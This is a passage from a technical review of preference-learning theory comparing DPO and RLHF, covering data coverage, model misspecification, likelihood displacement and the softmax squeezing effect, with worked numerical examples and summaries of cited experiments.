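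Their guarantee doesn't require reinforcement learning either. They prove the same bound for a version of DPO that considers only policies within a reverse KL of $2R'/\beta$, a constraint that their algorithm HyPO approximates. In the theory, the advantage comes from controlling how far the policy moves on its own responses. A bounded reward model provides some of that control, and a direct constraint would too.

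Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, took a less favorable view of RLHF. They assume that the reference policy gives every response some probability, and they assign a DPO objective of minus infinity to any policy that gives probability to a response the reference policy gives none. These conventions rule out the examples with a zero probability. Using earlier results for policies that are linear in known features, they conclude that PPO and DPO both need more data as coverage of the worst-covered candidate policy declines.

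The two analyses conflict less than they appear to. When $\beta$ is small, a distance of $2R'/\beta$ includes so many policies that local coverage can be nearly as demanding as global coverage. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors on rare responses. Song and colleagues likewise conjecture that RLHF would fail if the data covered only the optimal policy.

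Offline reinforcement learning has a stronger remedy called pessimism, which marks a response down according to how uncertain its reward is. Huang and colleagues prove that a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even when coverage of other policies is poor. This means that part of the failure comes from the algorithms, and using the same data better would fix that part. Pessimism does not help with a good response that nobody has compared. If the data compare only A and B, a pessimistic method will tend to avoid C and will never learn that C was the best choice.

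### When features point to a missing response

The examples so far treat each response as unrelated to the others. Language models generalize from features that responses share, which can help DPO. Song and colleagues constructed a case in which DPO finds an optimal response that is absent from the data, while lowering the probability of every response in the data.

Each response has two numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The features are (1, 0) for $y_1$, (½, ½) for $y_2$ and (0, 1) for $y_3$. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The published proof has the weights in the opposite order, which would make $y_1$ the best response.) The reference policy is uniform, and the dataset contains only comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$.

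The comparisons imply that $y_2$ is worth 4.5 more than $y_1$. The features change by the same amount from $y_2$ to $y_3$ as from $y_1$ to $y_2$, so a policy built on them has to value $y_3$ another 4.5 higher, which leaves nothing undetermined. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ move from one third each to about 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. The response that won in the data, $y_2$, correctly becomes about thirty times less likely, so a fall in the probability of chosen responses is not proof that training has gone wrong.

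In this setting, coverage means that the data span the directions in which features vary, which may take far fewer responses than the model can generate. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which spanned all 16 dimensions. The best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a fitted reward model raised the best response's probability, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. Both methods used the same features and extrapolated in the same direction.

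A second simulation removed the shared features. The data covered 250 of 500 responses, and DPO raised the average probability of the other 250, for which it had no reward information. This increase must come from some part of the setup other than the loss, such as the parameterization or the optimizer. With a separate logit for each response, a uniform starting policy and plain gradient descent, every step raises one covered logit by as much as it lowers another, so the unseen responses can only become less likely or stay the same.

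Extrapolation is useful only if the features reflect what people value. If $y_3$ were worth −5 because of a flaw that the two features don't capture, the comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$ would be the same, and DPO would still give $y_3$ a probability of 0.989. An explicit reward model restricted to those two features would make the same mistake.

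## Theory of limited samples and limited models

DPO can miss the optimum even when its dataset includes every response. If the sampling model writes a response once in 20,000 attempts, even a large dataset will contain it only a few times, which gives too few labels to learn much about it. DPO will also miss the optimum, no matter how many labels it has, if no setting of the model's weights produces the optimal policy.

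### How many pairs a fixed dataset needs

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the shortage of labels for a simple class of policies. Each response has a vector $\phi$ of $d$ numerical features, and the policy gives it a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$. Training adjusts only the $d$ weights in $\theta$. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, some setting $\theta^*$ of the weights gives the RLHF optimum exactly, and the reference policy's weights, $\theta = 0$, are within a distance $R$ of $\theta^*$.

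Their coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which

$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of the features among responses that $\pi$ writes. The inequality means that, in every direction of feature space, the optimal policy's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampled ones. The coverage conditions of Song and colleagues compare the probabilities of single responses instead.

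Suppose there are two possible responses. The sampling policy produces one 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, while the optimal policy would produce each half the time. A feature that distinguishes them has a variance of 0.0099 in the samples and 0.25 under the optimal policy, so $C \approx 25$. A pair of responses is also about 25 times more likely to be informative if it is drawn from the optimal policy. A pair is informative only if it contains both responses, which happens about 2% of the time under the sampling policy and 50% of the time under the optimal policy.

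Let $C(r)$ be the largest such constant for any sampling policy within distance $r$ of the optimum. It can never exceed $e^{2r}$. Kim and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from $n$ labeled pairs sampled from the starting policy, some problem exists on which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \gtrsim \min\left(\frac{C(R)}{n},\ \frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\gtrsim$ leaves out constant factors. If another model wrote the pairs, that model's coverage replaces $C(R)$.

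The proof uses a starting policy that produces one response almost every time, while the optimal policy spreads its probability almost evenly over all $d$ responses. With $R = 10$, each of the other responses appears about once in 22,000 samples, so a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains each about nine times. The $1/d^2$ cap arises because the candidate optimal policies are all nearly uniform, so even one chosen without data is close to the correct one.

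This lower bound applies to two-stage RLHF as much as to DPO if the reward model is trained only on those $n$ pairs. It can therefore help explain why new labels improve results, but not any advantage PPO has over DPO on the same labels.

### How fresh samples improve their own coverage

Kim and colleagues then analyze iterated DPO with an oracle that labels each round's $n$ pairs according to the true preference probabilities. In each round, DPO fits only the new batch and uses the original reference policy. If the policy is at distance $r_k$ from the optimum before a round, the squared distance afterwards is at most proportional to $C(r_k)/n$, where $C(r_k)$ is the coverage constant. This constant is smaller when the policy is closer to the optimum, which makes the next batch more informative.

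As a rough illustration, suppose $\beta = 1/R$ and drop the constants, so that $r_{k+1}^2 = R^2\,C(r_k)/n$, with $R = 10$, $C(r) = e^r$ and $n = 100{,}000$ pairs per round. Over four rounds, the distance falls from 10 to 4.7, 0.33, 0.037 and then 0.032. The coverage constant is about 22,000 in the first round, 109 in the second and 1.4 in the third. By the third round, coverage hardly matters, and the remaining error depends mainly on the batch size. If all 400,000 pairs had come from the starting policy, the same formula would give a distance of 2.3.

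By the theorem, the distance shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, by at least a constant factor per round, until it reaches a floor proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each batch must exceed a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, because a smaller first batch might not improve the policy at all. Fresh sampling does not remove this initial requirement. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that any learner, online or offline, can need about that many samples before it sees a good response.

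To bring the distance down to $\varepsilon$, a fixed dataset needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, with $C = C(R)$, while iterated DPO needs at most about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ in total. With $R = 10$ the formulas give:

| Coverage constant $C$ | Target distance $\varepsilon$ | Pairs needed in a fixed dataset | Pairs sufficient for iterated DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
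| 22,000 | 0.1 | 2.2 million | 101,000 |
| 22,000 | 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Kim and colleagues' "exponential separation" concerns the factor that multiplies $C$, which is $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a fixed dataset and $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ for iterated DPO. Both totals still grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. When the starting policy already covers the optimum well, the formulas establish no advantage for fresh samples, as the last row of the table shows. The formulas also omit large constants. With $\beta = 1/R$, the guarantee for iterated DPO includes a factor of about 2,800 and further factors that grow with the number of features. The table therefore shows how the requirements scale but does not predict the size of a real dataset.

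The most demanding assumption is the oracle, which must supply new labels in every round that follow the true preferences. If the labels come from an AI judge or a reward model with different preferences, the policy converges just as quickly to those preferences instead. If the reward model learned only from the original pairs, training on its labels cannot beat the lower bound for a fixed dataset.

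### Tests of the theory, and a design with two rounds

Kim and colleagues used reward models to label the data in their experiments. For Reddit summarization, they trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters for five rounds on its own fresh summaries, using a larger reward model to label each new set. The comparison run made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Iterated DPO kept improving, while the fixed-data run leveled off early and got worse after its first pass. Both runs started with the same pairs and used the same reward model, so the difference isn't explained by data from an outside source or a better reward model. But the iterated run received five sets of labeled pairs and the other run only one, so the advantage could come from fresher pairs, more pairs, or both.

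The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The untrained model scored 32.0%. Three passes of offline DPO raised this to 41.3%, while iterated DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third rounds. The shrinking gains fit the theory, but three points are too few to establish an exponential rate. Offline DPO scored higher than iterated DPO on two of the six other benchmarks, by 1.1 points on a science exam and 1.6 points on a test of truthfulness.

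The same experiments tested Kim and colleagues' prediction that updating the reference policy every round eventually collapses the trained policy onto the single highest-scoring response, through the compounding described earlier. REBEL, which fits differences in reward by regression, updates its reference this way. Its score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and slipped to 42.9% by the fifth, while a variant that subtracts part of the reward already learned rose to 44.1%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but a decline of less than one point is weak evidence of collapse.

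Kim and colleagues also propose a sampling scheme that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half comes from a G-optimal design, a fixed distribution over prompts and responses computed before training so that no response's features are poorly measured. The number of pairs needed then grows with $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ and no longer depends on the coverage constant, though the theorem measures error only in directions that matter under the optimal policy.

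The proof shows that well-chosen pairs can replace many rounds of sampling. But computing the design requires known features for every possible response to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model. The paper's experiments do not include it. A more practical suggestion, which follows from the main theorem, is to collect larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

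### When the model cannot represent the optimum

All these results assume that some setting of the weights produces the optimal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and divides the gap between RLHF and DPO into two parts. The first depends on what the reward model and the policy can represent, and remains even with unlimited labels and exact optimization. The second comes from having a finite number of labels.

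They call a model misspecified when no setting of its weights gives the correct answer, which is the true reward for a reward model and the RLHF optimum for a policy. They judge each method by the true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited labels, the possible outcomes are:

| Misspecified model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Policy only | RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better; online DPO may not close the gap |
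| Reward model only | DPO is at least as good as RLHF and sometimes better |
| Both, with equal expressive power | RLHF and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| Both, with unequal expressive power | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

An example shows why RLHF has an advantage when the policy is limited. Responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ have a reward of 1, $a_3$ has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The trained policy computes its probabilities from the responses' features, and the features of $a_3$ are the average of those of $a_1$ and $a_2$. The probabilities of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ must therefore be proportional to $e^{c}$, $e^{-c}$ and 1, respectively, for some number $c$. The policy can make $a_1$ more likely than $a_3$ only by making $a_2$ less likely than $a_3$.

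People prefer $a_1$ to $a_3$ as often as they prefer $a_2$ to $a_3$, so those two sets of labels push $c$ in opposite directions and cancel at $c = 0$. Comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ are evenly split, which also pulls $c$ toward zero. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy for every $\beta$, however bad $a_3$ is. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's value is 0.667.

RLHF first learns the true rewards, which its more flexible reward model can represent, and then searches for the policy with the highest value. That value is 0.890, reached at $c = 10$ or $c = -10$, where one good response gets more than 99.99% of the probability. A policy that could favor both good responses would reach 0.959. RLHF thus achieves a higher value by giving almost no probability to one of two equally good responses, a policy that no fit to the pairwise labels would select.

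The result reverses if the reward model has to use the averaged features and the policy is unrestricted. The reward model then gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF stays at the reference policy, while DPO reaches 0.959.

Shi and colleagues think that when the policy and the reward model are the same size, the policy is more likely to be the limited one. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token based on how the reference policy would continue from it and how good those continuations would be. That choice can be complicated even when the final reward is simple.

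### How the mix of pairs changes a limited model

The frequency of each comparison affects DPO's optimum when the policy is misspecified, although it did not in the three-response example at the start of this report. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes DPO as projecting the true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express, with weights that depend on how often each pair occurs. The projection can reverse the order of two responses or lower the average reward, even with infinite clean data.

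Another example from Shi and colleagues shows that both pair frequency and fresh samples can affect the result. It keeps the same features but sets the rewards at 24, 12 and 0, with $\beta = 1$ and $c$ limited to between −2 and 2. The reward model has the same restriction as the policy, so RLHF and offline DPO give the same result. If all pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest at about $c = 0.76$, where the policy assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.59, 0.13 and 0.28, making the worst response about twice as likely as the second-best.

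Raising $a_1$ further would reduce the loss on most comparisons, but it would worsen the fit to those of $a_2$ with $a_3$. In a fixed dataset, the share of those comparisons never changes. With online sampling, they become rarer as the policy shifts from $a_2$ toward $a_1$. The policy then moves to the limit $c = 2$, where it is (0.87, 0.02, 0.12), and its average reward rises from 15.8 to 21.0. Fresh pairs help here, even though the fixed dataset had unlimited labels on every response, because they make a limited model more accurate on the responses it writes, at the expense of others.

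This doesn't always work. In a similar example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO converged to the same poor policy as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective closer to RLHF's.

### Why a simple reward can need fewer labels than a policy

To isolate the effect of finite labels, Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which both the reward model and the policy can represent the right answer. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, where $k \ll d$, and a reward model can exploit this sparsity. The policy's choice of first token must also depend on the value of the second token, which in this task depends on many features, so the policy has to learn a dense set of weights from the same labels.

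The mean squared error in reward differences is at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for the reward model and at least about $d/n$ for DPO. With $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, these formulas give 0.03 and 0.10, leaving out constants. For the same $d$ and $k$, DPO's lower bound falls below the reward model's upper bound above about 1.1 million pairs, and the theorem no longer shows that the reward model is more accurate. The theorem also assumes that the reward model is trained with a penalty that favors sparse weights, and it fixes the second token's weights at their true values.

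Shi and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF outperformed online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO outperformed RLHF when they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 labels, an explicit reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and its advantage appeared as the number of labels fell. These results support the predicted directions, but the model tested is far smaller than current models.

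### When the optimum still favors the rejected response

Yang and colleagues, who argue that the equivalence holds only if the RLHF optimum favors the chosen response of every pair, express this as a condition on the reference policy:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's under the reference policy. The right side is the value this ratio must exceed for the optimal policy to make the chosen response more likely. Suppose the log ratio is −50, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. RLHF raises the log ratio by 10, to −40, so the rejected response is still far more likely under the optimal policy.

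As in the earlier three-response example, DPO with unlimited noisy labels stops at the same point. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the log ratio. They argue that the optima differ because the DPO loss keeps falling as the ratio rises, so training would push the ratio to infinity. This happens when every label on a pair agrees, whether or not the inequality holds. With such labels and a reference policy that favored neither response, RLHF with the true reward would stop at a log ratio of 10, while DPO's would keep rising. The inequality is therefore a test of whether the RLHF optimum ranks the pair as people do, not of whether DPO and RLHF agree.

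The condition still shows how often the KL penalty outweighs the reward. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, Yang and colleagues found violations in 45.5% of pairs. The reference policy's log ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward raised them by only 0.20 on average. That average implies a mean reward gap of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that people were almost indifferent between the responses.

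However, the scale of the rewards is doubtful. The dataset's name indicates that its labels come from ArmoRM, the reward model that Kim and colleagues used for chat. They multiplied its score differences by 100 to get preference probabilities. If the reference log ratios are roughly normally distributed, the same factor here would reduce the violation rate to about 30%. A response's log probability is also a sum over its tokens, so differences in length or phrasing can produce large gaps that have little to do with quality.

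Yang and colleagues also deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO achieved length-corrected win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2, while their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a margin in favor of chosen responses, achieved 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that the objective shared by DPO and RLHF is a poor one when the reference is bad. The test did not include an RLHF run from the same reference, so it cannot show that DPO missed the RLHF optimum.

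### How the shape of the loss affects the error

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) derives an error bound that covers DPO, IPO and several related losses. The bound compares the trained policy with $\pi^*$, the policy that would minimize the chosen loss on every pair if labels were unlimited. For DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, $\pi^*$ is the RLHF optimum. The theorem assumes that the model being trained can represent $\pi^*$.

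Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which the trained policy's average loss exceeds the minimum. A coverage constant $C$ limits how much larger the squared error in log probabilities can be on $\pi^*$'s responses than on those in the data. The curvature $c$ measures how steeply the loss rises as the policy moves away from the optimum, and $R$ limits the log ratio between the two responses in a pair. Then

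$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}$$

A small $c$ weakens the guarantee because, when the loss is nearly flat, a policy can be far from the optimum while its loss is almost minimal. Poor coverage magnifies the error on responses that the optimal policy would generate. Unlike global coverage, this coverage condition concerns only the optimal policy's responses. Shared features can also make $C$ much smaller than the largest probability ratio.

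IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss flattens exponentially as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grows. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two on Reddit summarization with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. At the end of training, the average log ratio was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, and the estimated curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. DPO's summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then deteriorated sharply. IPO's summaries peaked in quality at about the same time and then stayed nearly constant.

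The bound predicts which loss is more stable but not the size of the difference. With $C = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the IPO measurements give a limit of about 0.36, while the DPO measurements give a limit above $10^{32}$, which is too large to rule anything out. The bound also compares each loss with its own $\pi^*$, so it does not account for the disadvantage of IPO's different goal.

### What the theorems leave out for large networks

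Kim and colleagues' coverage constant depends on fixed, known features. A large network changes its internal features during training, and one update can alter its probabilities for many unrelated prompts. Nobody can calculate the constant for such a network without knowing the optimal policy, so nobody can check whether a given dataset falls in the first or last row of the table above. The lower bound also describes the worst case. It proves that some problems require very large fixed datasets, but it doesn't prove that summarization or chat is among them.

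The theorems also assume that training finds the minimum of the loss, or comes within a known distance of it. The DPO loss is convex for the policies Kim and colleagues study, so gradient descent can reach its minimum. But a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, and developers usually stop after a few passes over the data. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a restriction on the set of available policies. Their bound then requires that the restricted set still contain $\pi^*$, which is hard to verify for a real training run.

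The assumption of exact optimization can also hide a difficulty for RLHF. In Shi and colleagues' example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the value is the same for $c$ and $-c$, so its slope at the reference policy is zero. Reinforcement learning that starts at that policy and follows the exact gradient would never leave it, although much better policies exist. Random variation in the sampled responses would eventually move it away, but the theorem covers only the best available policy, not how long this would take.

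Distance from the optimal policy is also an imperfect measure of quality. In the same example, a policy that always writes $a_1$ gives only answers with the highest possible reward, but it is infinitely far from the unrestricted optimum by the KL measure that Agarwal and colleagues use, because it never writes $a_2$.

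## Measurements of where probability goes during offline training

Researchers who track response probabilities during DPO training often find that the chosen responses become less likely. The loss can still fall because it depends only on how the ratio between the chosen and rejected probabilities changes. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and $\beta = 1$. If training lowers these to 0.2 and 0.01, the ratio rises from 4 to 20 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.182. Raising the chosen response to 0.8 and lowering the rejected one to 0.04 would give the same loss. In the first case, though, the pair's total probability falls from 0.5 to 0.21, and the other 0.29 goes to responses outside the pair.

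*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives measurements for GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs of dialogue responses. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6, so the preference loss fell. A thousand passes is far more than developers would normally run, but less extreme training shows the same pattern. In *ACPO* (2026), which applies DPO to a model that handles images and text, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rises briefly and then declines along with that of the rejected ones.

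During offline training, the average log probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the loss decreases. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

### How a step that favors a response can make it less likely

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fall to the shape of the logarithm. If the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, taking 0.01 from the rejected response improves the log ratio about four times as much as giving 0.01 to the chosen one. That explains why lowering the rejected response's probability is an efficient way to reduce the loss, but training changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting weights. If each response had its own logit, as in the earlier example with comparisons of A and B only, a small probability would also change less when its logit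 changed. This would cancel the effect of the logarithm's steeper slope at small probabilities, and the chosen response would always become more likely.

Displacement therefore requires responses to share weights. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out what one small training step on a single pair does in that case. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log probabilities with respect to the model's weights. In terms of log probabilities, their result is

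$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) = s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) = s\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $s$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and how well the policy already separates the pair. The step moves the weights along $g_w$, to raise the chosen response, and against $g_l$, to lower the rejected one. If the two gradients overlap, the second movement partly undoes the first. With $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the chosen response's log probability changes by $-s$ and the rejected one's by $-3s$. The log ratio still rises by $2s$.

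The chosen response's log probability falls only if the overlap between the two responses' gradients, $g_w\cdot g_l$, exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient. Jian and colleagues tracked these quantities while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The chosen response's log probability rose slowly at first, then fell as $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$ went from positive to negative.

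For any third response $z$, the same algebra gives a change of $s\,g_z\cdot(g_w - g_l)$. A response outside the pair gains most when the weight change that would raise it is similar to the one that separates the pair, regardless of the response's quality.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

A fall in the chosen response's probability can be harmless, as in the earlier case where DPO finds a better response outside the data. Razin and colleagues therefore call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

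To tell the two apart, they used a dataset of prompts that each contain a statement and ask the model to agree or disagree in a single token. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts. "Variants" are the same word with different capitalization or a leading space, which language models treat as separate tokens.

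| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Similar tokens that gained | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variant of "No" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
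| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03 for Llama-3-8B, was harmless because the tokens with notable gains were other ways of writing "yes". The harmful cases occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

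Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or the initial fine-tuning. But displacement occurred in these runs with only one example and one token, and Razin and colleagues got similar results from base models without the initial fine-tuning. It also occurred with IPO in place of DPO.

The Llama result also contradicts a claim by Jian and colleagues that the rejected response always loses at least as much probability as the chosen one. "Yes" started at 0.99 and lost 0.96, while "No" had at most 0.01 to lose. The claim does hold for log probabilities, as the step formulas show.

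### Why similar answers push probability toward the opposite one

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the model's last layer. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. The last layer holds one vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and the token's logit is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$. For a pair of single tokens,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} = h\cdot(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

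The analysis treats $h$ as directly trainable, so each step moves it in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. The logit of any other token then changes in proportion to the inner product of its vector with that difference.

Suppose two numbers describe each token, the first standing for negation and the second for emphasis. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (2, 2) and "Yes" (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, −1). The negation that the two words share has cancelled, and all that remains is a push against emphasis. Moving $h$ three units in this direction lowers the logit of "No" by 3 and that of "Never" by 6, and leaves "Yes" unchanged. If the three tokens began with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end with about 0.30, 0.001 and 0.70. The policy now prefers "No" to "Never" by more than 300 to 1, and it usually answers "Yes". (Real training also changes the token vectors, which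 this example holds fixed.)

With longer responses, the hidden vectors at every position come into play. The theorem for this case contains the inner products between the chosen response's hidden vectors and the rejected one's, minus those among the chosen response's own. Each has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients are mostly positive in practice, set them all to one, and obtained the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

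$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_l^{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y^{<k}}$ is the hidden vector after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response. The score has the same form as the condition $g_w\cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$ above, with summed hidden vectors in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing it requires one forward pass over the data and no training.

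To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and took groups of 512 pairs from the bottom, the top and three points in between. They trained a model on each group separately. For every model, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses became less likely in the high-scoring groups and more likely in the low-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the responses and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

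Part of the score's success may come from response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors of different responses are positive. If they all equaled a constant $c$, the score would be $c\,|y_w|\,(|y_l| - |y_w|)$. A 100-token chosen response paired with a 150-token rejected one would score $5{,}000c$, and swapping the labels would give $-7{,}500c$. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often the longer one. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version of the score that divides by the lengths.

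### Training a model to refuse made it comply

In the experiment with the clearest practical consequences, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from each model, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above other responses and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs of responses.

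On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out requests. Refusal was the only goal of this training, so the drops don't reflect the common trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, much like the choice between "No" and "Never". Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so reward model errors do not explain the damage.

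Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which favored pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal. Training on these raised the refusal rates. The smaller dataset doesn't explain the rise, because less training could at best have prevented a fall. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rates dropped again. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

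All the pairs that caused the damage were on-policy. A different set, with responses from various other models and labels from people, caused no displacement and no loss of refusals. Sampling from the model being trained therefore doesn't prevent catastrophic displacement, and can encourage it, because a model that usually gives the same kind of answer will produce pairs of similar responses. The samples were drawn once, before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether drawing new ones in each round would have corrected the problem. It might have, because the policy would have begun to produce compliant answers, which the judge could then mark as worse.

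### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second mechanism, which depends on how likely the rejected response was to begin with. It comes from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. Consider a step that only lowers the log probability of token $y$. With a step size of $s$, it changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -s\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +s\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

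The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the logit of the most likely one increases the most. The table shows one step with $s = 1$ on four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| B | 0.070 | 0.032 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| D | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

Pushing down D, which had a probability of only 0.001, raises A's probability by 0.055. Almost all of that increase comes from B and C, which lose more than half their probability although the step did not target them. Pushing down A instead spreads a small amount of probability over the other three. Ren and Sutherland proved that the targeted token's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises. Their analysis also indicates that the squeeze is stronger when the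 distribution is more concentrated and the targeted token is less likely.

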